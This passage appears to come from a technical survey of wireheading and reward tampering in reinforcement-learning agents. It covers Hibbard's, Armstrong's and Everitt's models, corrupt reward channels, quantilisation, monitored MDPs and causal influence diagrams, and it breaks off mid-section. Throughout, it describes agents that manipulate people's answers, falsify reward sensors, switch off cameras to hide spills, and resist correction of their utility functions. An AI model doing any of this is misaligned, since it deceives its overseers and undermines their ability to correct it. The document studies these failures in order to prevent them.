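The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone's home or workplace. Suppose the drone thinks the person is equally likely to want either destination. A correct delivery to the home is worth 1, one to the workplace is worth 0.6 because it takes longer, and a wrong delivery is worth nothing. If the drone phones and asks, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If a leading question gets the answer "home" nine times in ten, and $P(u \mid h)$ treats every answer as accurate, the drone will ask the leading question because its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.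 $P(u \mid h)$ could instead discount answers to leading questions, since the history $h$ includes the drone's own words. Whether the learner manipulates people therefore depends on how well the designer has defined what counts as evidence.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied when agents that are still learning their values have a motive to interfere with that learning, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, observed that Dewey's weighted sum is a single utility function that never changes. The agent can learn which candidate to favour without changing the function it maximises, so it has no reason to prevent its own learning.

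### The self-modelling agent

The agents described so far choose actions by looking ahead, as AIXI does. Hibbard noted that real agents lack the computing power for this, and that the calculation assumes the agent will keep its present abilities. A robot that plans this way cannot work out the benefit of a faster processor, because it would need that processor to run the calculation.

His alternative is an agent that learns from its own record how well actions turn out. At time $t$ it goes through four stages.

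1. For each past step $i$, it calculates the value that followed:

$$ov_t(i) = \mathrm{discrete}\left(\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1 - \gamma^{\,t-i+1}}\right)$$

2. It adds these values to its history as if it had observed them, so that each observation $o_i$ becomes a pair $o'_i = (o_i, ov_t(i))$.
3. It finds the most probable program for this enlarged history $h'_t$, by the same rule as before. The program now has to account for the agent's values as well as its observations.
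4. For each available action $a$, it uses the program to predict the next value, and takes the action with the highest expected value:

$$v(h_t a) = \sum_r r \cdot P\big(ov_t(t+1) = r \mid h'_t a\big)$$

The sum in the first formula discounts later utilities by $\gamma$. It has to stop at the present, so the division scales it up to what an endless sum would give. The function "discrete" rounds the result to one of a finite set of numbers. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and the robot fetches a mop, mops the floor and then keeps it clean, with utilities of 0, 1 and 1. The values of the three steps are 0.75/0.875 ≈ 0.86, 1.5/0.75 = 2 and 1/0.5 = 2, where 2 is the highest possible value. Fetching the mop leaves the floor dirty, but it gets a positive value because the two later steps have positive utilities.

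The agent compares only its next actions, so it needs no assumption about what form it will take later. If larger memories have led to higher values in the past, the program can learn this and predict a benefit from the next upgrade. Hibbard compares this to chess, where a study by Ferreira found an approximate relation between a program's rating and how many moves ahead it searches. Someone who knows the relation can estimate an improved program's strength before building it.

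AIXI's hypotheses cannot include AIXI itself, but this agent's model can include the agent. Hibbard sees no circularity here, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only an approximate model of itself. The program that models the agent also models any other agents it observes. Shorter programs have a higher prior weight, so a single explanation that covers both the agent's own improvements and those of others tends to get more weight than two separate ones. A cleaning robot could therefore learn the value of a bigger battery by watching another robot get one.

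This approach has a drawback that the look-ahead formula avoids. The value of a past action reflects whatever the agent did next, including its mistakes. If the robot fetched the mop and then wandered off, the record makes fetching the mop look useless. If neither the agent nor anyone it has watched has tried an action, the prediction depends entirely on how well the program generalises.

### When people are the source of value

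Hibbard wanted the utility in this scheme to come from people, but he doubted that they could write their values down. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. When researchers secretly handed them the other photograph, many readily explained why they had preferred it. The book proposes learning a model of each person and asking the modelled person to rate situations from 0 to 1. The utility is the average of everyone's ratings.

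The resulting function, $u_{human\_values}(h_l, h_k, h_j)$, has three arguments. The agent learns its model of the world from $h_l$, takes the people as they are at the end of $h_k$, and has them imagine and rate the world at the end of $h_j$. The designer has to decide which point in time the people should be taken from, and Hibbard found a problem with each of the two obvious choices.

One option is to evaluate each action $a_i$ using people's values at step $i-1$, just before the action. The agent then adapts as people change their minds, but Hibbard warns that it also has an incentive to change people so that they give higher ratings. The incentive is indirect because each action is rated using the values people held before it. If the robot persuades the staff to tolerate stains, the rating of that action stays the same, but every later action gets a higher rating. A robot that repeats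 the persuasion every morning will build up a record in which persuasion correlates with high values.

The other choice is to evaluate all past actions by the values people hold at a single date $k(t)$, which the agent's definition moves forward over time. The same people then rate the whole record, so the model learns no connection between actions and changes in the raters. But the agent now maximises utility by the values of one date, which its definition will later replace with those of another. It can do better by its current values if it deletes the instruction that moves the date forward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* treats Armstrong's motivated value selection as one case of this inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. Another case is an agent that maximises utility under a constraint and gains by removing the constraint.

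Hibbard's solution keeps the first choice and gives a value of zero to any action that raises people's ratings by changing the people. Let $pv_t(i, i-1, k)$ be the value of action $a_i$ when people from step $k$ rate everything that followed it, using the model from step $i-1$. The agent compares the ratings of people at a later step $n$ with those of people just before the action:

$$\delta_t(i-1, n) = pv_t(i, i-1, n) - pv_t(i, i-1, i-1)$$

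Both terms rate the same events with the same model and weights, so a positive $\delta$ means that people have become easier to please. Hibbard offers three possible conditions for an action to keep its value, of which the designer picks one:

- Condition 1: $\delta_t(i-1,n) \le 0$ for every $n$ from $i$ to $t$.
- Condition 2: $\sum_{n=i}^{t} \delta_t(i-1,n) \le 0$, so the average change is not positive.
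- Condition 3: $\sum_{n=i}^{t} (n-i+1)\,\delta_t(i-1,n) \le 0$, so a straight line fitted to the changes, starting from zero just before the action, does not slope upwards.

Suppose three steps have passed since the action, and the staff's ratings of those steps differ from their earlier ratings as follows.

| What the robot did | $\delta$ at the three steps | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
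|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mopped, and nobody's standards changed | 0, 0, 0 | keeps value | keeps value | keeps value |
| Flattered the staff, who later resented it | +0.3, 0, −0.2 | zero | zero (sum +0.1) | keeps value (sum −0.3) |
| Lectured the staff, who were annoyed and then came round | −0.3, 0, +0.2 | zero | keeps value (sum −0.1) | zero (sum +0.3) |
| Convinced the staff for good that stains are harmless | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | zero | zero (sum +0.9) | zero (sum +1.8) |

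Condition 1 blocks both the lecture and the flattery. Condition 2 allows the lecture even though it leaves the staff easier to please, because their early annoyance outweighs the later change. Condition 3 gives more weight to later changes, so it blocks the lecture, but it allows the flattery.

All three conditions measure how people changed after an action, whether or not the action caused the change. If the staff get a pay rise while the robot is mopping and become more cheerful about everything, the mopping may lose its value. The conditions also don't distinguish between deceiving people and helping them. An agent could get zero for curing someone's depression, and it would pass if it made people harder to please.

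Even a perfect condition would only correct the record of past actions, and the agent's model would still have to generalise from that record for the agent to avoid similar actions in future. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model will generalise well, and suggests estimating the probability instead. He expects practical AI systems to rely on statistical learning, so their safety may have to depend on statistical confidence too.

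### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked the more general question of whether an agent that can rewrite itself will want to. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each move, and its initial utility function equals that reward. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways:

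- The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- The ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on following its present policy whatever it does to itself.
- The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have.

For example, suppose that good play averages a utility of 0.6 per move, that an agent with the constant function plays carelessly and averages 0.1, both measured by the original function, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. The total discounted utility of an endless run of moves is then ten times the average per move.

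| Agent | Value it expects without the command | Value it expects with the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, since no policy can be worth more than 10. It may then act only to survive and keep receiving its constant utility, as in Ring and Orseau's special case. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command or damage its own circuits by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone. Later work on reward tampering uses the same principle under the name current-reward-function optimisation.

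Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function, in all the situations it actually reaches. The designer doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes such as speeding up its code. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* had earlier proved that an optimal agent will not modify itself, but the proof assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption and pointed out that Hibbard's result establishes only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is true even of ignorant agents.

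The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do and that modifications leave its beliefs about the world unchanged. If the designers gave the realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it has a reason to stop the learning, which is the same difficulty as Hibbard's moving date. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

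The theorem also does not cover tampering with the percept that the utility function takes as input. The realistic chess agent will not rewrite its utility function to return 1, but Everitt and colleagues note that it might alter the chessboard program to send a high reward when the agent has not won.

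## Reward as evidence: false and missing signals

The chess agent can gain by falsifying its reward because its utility function measures the reward itself. It would have less reason to do so if it treated the reward only as evidence, as someone who wants a warm room treats a thermometer reading. It would then have to handle rewards that it had falsified itself, that were wrong for other reasons, or that were missing.

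### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter assume a principal, a person or program with the true utility function $u^*$. The agent takes an action, which leads to a state $s$. The principal sees the state and emits an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, but the agent receives only the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where the delusion function $d_s$ is part of the state. In the office, the principal could be a caretaker who types in a score, and $d_s$ could be a chip in the robot's receiver. If the robot has set the chip to output 1, it receives a 1 whatever the caretaker types.

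The agent does not know $u^*$ and has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts events: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the number $r$ will arrive in that state. $C$ concerns what the principal wants: $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of all candidates with $u(s) = r$. The value of an action is

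$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s,r)$$

The agent considers each possible next state and reward, updates its beliefs about $u$ as if the reward were accurate, and scores the state by the updated beliefs.

This formula alone doesn't help, because only candidates with $u(s) = r$ remain after the update. The average of $u(s)$ is then exactly $r$, so the agent maximises expected observed reward, like any reinforcement learner.

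The paper shows this effect with a chess agent, and the same effect can arise in the office. Suppose the robot can leave papers on the floor or throw them away. Leaving them is worth 0. Throwing them away is worth −1 if the caretaker wants them, which has probability 2/3, and 1 if they are rubbish, which has probability 1/3. The expected value of throwing them away is −1/3, so the robot should leave them. But it could also manufacture evidence for the wish that is easier to satisfy, by throwing the papers away and setting the chip to output 1. Only the rubbish hypothesis gives that state a utility of 1, so the robot's updated beliefs would give that hypothesis probability 1, which makes the plan worth 1.

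Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent to consistency-preserving actions. An action qualifies if, for every state $s$ it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The plan with the chip fails this test because the robot is certain to see a reward of 1, but under its beliefs about the caretaker, a utility of 1 has a probability of only 1/3. Throwing the papers away without the chip passes because, under both sets of beliefs, a reward of 1 has probability 1/3 and a reward of −1 has probability 2/3.

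The no-wireheading theorem needs the restriction for a single cancellation. Bayes' rule gives $C(u \mid s,r) = C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u)/C(r \mid s)$, where $C(r \mid s,u)$ is 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the rewards the agent expects to see, the updated belief is

$$\sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\, C(r \mid s,u)\, C(u) = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

The first step works only if $B(r \mid s)$ equals $C(r \mid s)$. The value of an action then reduces to $\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which no longer contains $r$. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it has no incentive to choose an action in the hope that the reward will push its beliefs in a convenient direction. Armstrong had proposed a closely related principle, the conservation of expected ethics.

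Everitt and Hutter decided against giving the agent the reduced formula directly, because its utility function would then change slightly after every reward, giving it a reason to stop learning. The restricted agent is instead defined to maximise utility according to the beliefs it will have after the reward, so learning does not conflict with its goal.

The theorem removes the agent's incentive for delusion but doesn't rule out every delusion. If the robot leaves the papers, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so a chip that always outputs 0 passes the test. Everitt and Hutter claim that in their example this chip, and one that swaps 1 and −1, pass whichever action the agent takes. By their own definition, the chips pass only for the neutral action, leaving the papers. If the robot throws the papers away, the swap makes a 1 twice as likely as a −1, while the robot's beliefs about the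 caretaker give the opposite odds. Everitt and Hutter exclude the remaining cases by assuming that delusion takes deliberate effort, which an agent with nothing to gain will not make.

The theorem also depends on the candidate utility functions. One candidate might be that the principal values the observed number itself. No reward can rule it out, because it is consistent with every number the agent could observe. An agent that believed it would want to use the chip, and only a low prior probability protects against this.

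The designer must also make $B$ and $C$ agree in every undeluded state. Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy world with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, where they could derive $C$ from $B$ using two states known to be undeluded. The ordinary reward agent always picked a delusion that returned the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose among consistency-preserving actions, which under most settings led only to undeluded states.

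All of this concerns an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It can't use what it learns from the reward to choose a later action, so it has no use for an unaltered signal. Everitt and Hutter expect that an agent that acts repeatedly would prefer unaltered signals, since altering a signal can't add information to it, but they did not prove this. The one-shot setting also leaves out tampering in stages, such as installing a chip today that takes effect tomorrow.

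The test is also strict, because it applies to every state that has any chance of occurring. If the robot thinks mopping near the kettle has a one-in-a-million chance of shorting its receiver so that it always outputs 1, mopping there may fail the test. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action passes, and ask whether it would be enough for the condition to hold on average.

### When the channel is wrong by itself

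Value reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is accurate unless the agent interferes with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, which earned it a high score while it lost every race. In another, a household robot learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

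Their corrupt reward Markov decision process adds two things to the ordinary model. Each state has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and a corruption function $\kappa_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s) = \kappa_s(\dot R(s))$$

In the shower, $\kappa_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is, while in an uncorrupted state it returns the true reward. Wireheading can be modelled the same way, as a set of states in which the agent has taken over the channel. The agent always knows which state it is in but doesn't know $\dot R$ or $\kappa$. Unlike random noise, this error does not average out over repeated visits to a state.

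The model measures performance by regret, the amount of true reward by which an agent falls short of one that knew the world from the start. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the worlds that the agent might be in. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\text{worst-case regret of } \pi \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'}\,(\text{worst-case regret of } \pi')$$

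Three rooms are enough to show why. Suppose the robot can go to any room and stay there.

| Room | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shower room | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In world A the channel reports the true reward, and in world B it reports 1 minus the true reward. The robot gets the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In every room the two true rewards add up to 1, so over 100 steps the robot's totals in the two worlds add up to 100. The best possible total is 100 in either world, so the two regrets also add up to 100, and at least one is 50 or more. The largest possible regret is 100, so no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum. Staying in the hall gives a regret of exactly 50, as does picking a room at random. The general proof constructs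 such a counterpart for every world.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because without limits on how the reward can be corrupted, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They therefore assume that the designers know certain states are safe, that at most $q$ of the other, "risky" states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful.

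Even then, two natural agents can do almost as badly as possible. One maximises expected observed reward, and the other maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. With $n$ risky states, each agent can have an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, or 0.99 for 100 states. The first agent fails when the state with the highest observed reward is corrupt. The second agent visits all the states and settles in the one that its beliefs favour. But the same observations could come from a world with only two corrupt states, in which the chosen state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest.

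This is again a worst case, and an agent that correctly believes such a world is unlikely will usually do better. But the result shows that treating reward as evidence gives no guarantee unless the agent can find out which reports are wrong.

### Checking reports against each other

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so if a state shows a falsely high reward, nothing the agent observes in other states will contradict it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, or a blank if it cannot observe that reward from $s$. Whether a report is corrupt depends on the state in which the agent receives it.

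Suppose the true rewards are 1 in the kitchen, 0.5 in the hall and 0 in the shower room, and the robot knows that at most one room corrupts its reports. After enough visits, it has collected the following:

| Where the robot is | Report on the kitchen | Report on the hall | Report on the shower room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shower room | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary learner would get only each room's report about itself, and these are 1, 0.5 and 1. It could not tell whether the kitchen, the shower room or neither was corrupt. In the full table, two of the three reports in every column agree. At most one room is corrupt, so the majority must be right, and the robot also learns that the shower room is corrupt.

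In general, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. Of $2q + 1$ observing states, at most $q$ are wrong, so the majority are correct. The average regret of the agent that maximises true reward then falls to zero over time. The expected learning time is at most $4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$ steps, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states and $D$ is the greatest expected travel time between two states by the quickest route. For a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, this bound is about $8 \times 10^{16}$ steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn quickly.

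Everitt and colleagues think two kinds of feedback could realistically meet the condition. A person could carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, which is a safe state. The agent could also learn values from stories, which it can hear in many places and which can describe any state. In principle, another agent's rewards could provide reports too.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward function from a person's actions, is a borderline case because those actions mostly carry information about nearby states. In one of the paper's examples, the agent systematically misreads what a person does in one state and concludes that the person wants to be there. It never discovers the mistake because no other state provides evidence about whether the person does. The example is relevant to a dispute among safety researchers, some of whom argued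 that such agents have no incentive to corrupt data they use only as evidence. The agent in the example has no such incentive but still ends up in the corrupt state.

Majority voting corrects only errors that depend on where the agent receives the report. A caretaker who wrongly thinks that bleach is good for carpets will give the same bad report in every room, so the majority will be wrong too. Everitt and colleagues say that errors of judgement probably need different assumptions. They also leave open what happens if the agent can change the corruption function, for example by building a delusion box. A robot that carries its own chip would corrupt the reports in every room it enters. Later work tested a related idea, decoupled approval, in trained agents.

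### Quantilisation

An agent without such cross-checks can reduce the damage by not always seeking the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilising agent with threshold $\delta$ visits every state, picks one at random from those with observed reward at least $\delta$, and stays there.

A lower threshold gives a larger pool, which makes a corrupt state a less likely choice but also admits states with lower rewards. Under the earlier assumptions, with at most $q$ corrupt states out of $|S|$, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, and the average regret is then at most

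$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Randomising helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser would pick, and randomising would achieve nothing if they were scattered at random.

The agent has to choose randomly among states rather than actions. Many learning agents mostly take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. If almost every action leads to the corrupt state, a random action will usually lead there too.

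Everitt and colleagues tested these agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action in each state and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate. Its softmax version chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last row gives the calculated average for an agent that picks at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and stays there.

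| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Random choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, with an average observed reward of 0.92. The quantilising agents had similar observed rewards, but their true rewards were mostly much higher than Q-learning's. Their results varied widely between runs, as expected if each run ends on either a goal tile or the corrupt one.

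All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit the same other tiles, so by definition they should perform equally well. With two or four goal tiles, the results are fairly close to the calculated values. With one goal tile, the two higher thresholds did far worse than a random choice, and the paper doesn't explain why. The regret bound does not apply to this grid, because most of its tiles have a low reward.

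In most tasks, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one state. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies that get their reward from different states, but they call it unsuitable for practical use. They speculate that it would help in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning, because an agent that accepted a score about 20% lower could choose from a large range of winning policies. They also think it might seldom wirehead if overriding a sensor takes a rare and deliberate sequence of actions.

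### Rewards that the agent never sees

A reward may also fail to arrive. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no penalty, but the spill is still bad. The robot should not conclude that any behaviour is acceptable when nobody is watching, or that damaging the sensors is a good way to avoid penalties.

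Their model separates the environment from a monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the environment produces a reward $r^E$. The monitor passes on a proxy reward $\hat r^E$, which may be a number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning that the reward is unobservable. Monitoring may also have a cost or benefit of its own, $r^M$, which the agent always sees. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of

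$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1}\,\big(r^E_t + r^M_t\big)$$

so the environment's rewards count whether or not the agent sees them. The monitor affects what the agent observes but not how the environment judges it.

Suppose a spill has a reward of −1 and the robot can switch the camera off. If the robot records each missing reward as 0, it will learn that spills are harmless while the camera is off, and that switching the camera off increases its total reward. In the monitored process, the spill adds −1 to the total whether the camera is on or off, so the robot gains nothing by hiding it.

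*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which the best policy collects a reward the agent never observes. The agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the far right. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, and pressing the button carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button.

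To learn this policy, however, the agent has to press the button at some point. Many learning methods are optimistic, assuming that an untried option is excellent until experience shows otherwise. An optimistic agent picks up the nearer, small coin and sees no reward, so its estimate of the coin's value never falls and it keeps going back. Parisi and colleagues instead have the agent regularly seek out the combination of state and action it has tried least. They prove that it eventually learns the best policy, provided that every reward is observable under some circumstances and that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it reports either the exact reward or nothing.

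The truthfulness assumption rules out the false signals of the corrupt reward model. A photograph placed in front of the lens would violate the assumption, because the monitor would report a wrong number. The agent cannot gain by hiding its rewards, but the guarantees don't cover an agent that can falsify its rewards.

An agent may never be able to observe some rewards, such as those in a storeroom without a camera. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) consider all the processes that the agent cannot tell apart because they differ only in those hidden rewards. Their agent aims for the policy that is best if every hidden reward has the lowest possible value. In their illustration, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to an outcome that the agent can never see. The agent takes the gold, even though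 the third path might lead to a more valuable treasure chest.

As in the no-free-lunch theorem, different worlds produce identical data. But here $\bot$ marks the missing rewards, so the agent can be pessimistic about them and still trust the others. It first has to work out which rewards are never observable and which it has not observed yet. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternates between acting on pessimistic estimates and trying to observe rewards it has not yet seen. They proved the first bound on how much experience such an agent needs, and their algorithm learned faster than the earlier method on four dozen benchmark tasks. Pessimism can still make an agent neglect useful work. A cleaning robot that followed this rule would treat every action in the storeroom as the worst possible and stay out, even though the floor there needs mopping too.

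In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) let the agent generalise instead. Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid, gaining 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. A neural network learns to predict rewards from the ones the robot observes, and the robot uses these predictions everywhere. The robot came close to the best policy even in some settings where, without generalisation, no agent could know whether its policy was the best. Agents that ignored missing rewards or counted them as 0 could end up with worse policies.

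The predictions can also be wrong. A robot that has only observed rewards for watering ordinary plants might water a cactus. To guard against such errors, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward models, sample $N$ of them at each learning step, and improve the policy according to the average of the $k$ most pessimistic. A small $k$ makes the robot cautious where the models disagree.

### Receiving a reward without observing it

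In the monitored process, an agent can earn a reward that never appears in its percept. The researchers use "receive" both for observing a reward and for earning one. In the original paper, the household robot "will not receive positive rewards" for washing dishes while the owner is out. In *Beyond Optimism*, the agent that takes the large coin without pressing the button "still receives the positive reward".

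The third sense of reward, a change in the agent's parameters, can differ from the other two. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's system trains the network that estimates action values on the predicted reward instead of the environment's reward. Watering an unmonitored plant can therefore change the robot's parameters even though the robot receives no numerical reward, and the size of the change depends on the prediction.

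When a human supervisor leaves, nobody reports the rewards, but Kazemipour and colleagues say that the task has not changed because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. On this account, an unseen reward is whatever the supervisor would have reported. That matches the true reward only if the supervisor would have judged correctly, and a robot that had hidden the papers under a rug could have fooled a supervisor who was in the room.

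## The reward process drawn as a causal diagram

The office robot can raise its observed reward by hanging a photograph in front of the lens or by rewriting its scoring program, but these methods interfere with different parts of the reward channel. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2019, Everitt and colleagues drew the channel as a causal diagram. They used it to identify which parts an agent would gain by changing and which agent designs remove that gain.

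### Reading the diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes, which stand for uncertain quantities, and arrows between them. There are three types of node:

- A chance node, drawn as a circle, is something the agent does not decide, such as the state of the floor.
- A decision node, drawn as a square, is one of the agent's actions.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is a number, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these numbers.

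A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means that one quantity can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node marks what the agent knows when it decides. For one step of cleaning, the diagram is

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$$

where the robot's action $A_1$ affects the state of the office $S_2$, which affects the reward $R_2$.

An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. It can have an instrumental goal to control a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that quantity to a utility node. The robot may therefore have a reason to control the state of the floor. It has no reason to control the weather, which it cannot affect, or the colour of its bucket, which does not affect the reward.

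Sometimes every path from a quantity to the rewards passes through the agent's own later actions. For example, if the reward depends only on the floor, the robot's battery gauge affects the reward only through what the robot does after reading it. The robot gains nothing by falsifying the gauge, though it may gain by making it more informative.

This method can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one quantity may depend on another. For example, if the scoring program already outputs 1 for every picture, an arrow still leads from the program to the reward, but the robot gains nothing by rewriting the program.

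### Where an agent can tamper

Everitt and colleagues give the reward function a node of its own. At time $t$ the agent's reward comes from the implemented function $\Theta^R_t$, while the designer intended the function $\Theta^R_*$. The observed and true rewards are

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$$

The new node opens a path from the agent's action to its reward that bypasses the state of the office. Another node, $\Theta^O_t$, represents how the sensors turn the state into the observation $O_t$ that the reward function receives.

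| Type of tampering | What the agent changes | Path to the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading, in the paper's narrow sense | the reward function's code or output | $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ | a robot rewrites its scoring program |
| Feedback tampering | how people train or update the reward function | $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ | a robot replaces the manufacturer's wireless update with its own |
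| Input tampering | the information that the reward function receives | $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | a car uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving |

Wireheading and feedback tampering both change the reward function, so Everitt and colleagues group them as reward function tampering. Placing a photograph in front of the lens is input tampering. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its picture depends on the full state of the office in the same way as before. But the picture no longer depends on the stains, the part of the state that matters for the task.

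The designer has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function. An ordinary Markov decision process does not specify this, so it cannot by itself show whether an action is tampering.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the designer wants only diamonds in the goal area. The agent's observed reward at each step now depends on two parameters:

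$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each parameter is either 1 or −1 and switches when the agent steps on its tile. At the start, the function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the parameters change to their intended values, 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent tampers if it steps on a parameter tile or walks around the user to avoid the correction.

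The paper describes how optimal agents behave here but doesn't give their returns, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. At the start, a rock counts as 1 and a diamond as −1. Bringing in an object takes ten steps, and so does switching a parameter. The user stands on the direct route to the objects, and walking around the user adds two steps.

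An ordinary agent, which maximises total observed reward, walks around the user and brings in both rocks. It then switches the diamond parameter to 1 and brings in the diamond. The rocks arrive after 12 and 22 steps and the diamond after 42, so the observed return is 88 + 78 + 58 = 224. Under the intended reward function, the return is −88 − 78 + 58 = −108.

An agent that scores its plans with its current reward function maximises

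$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$$

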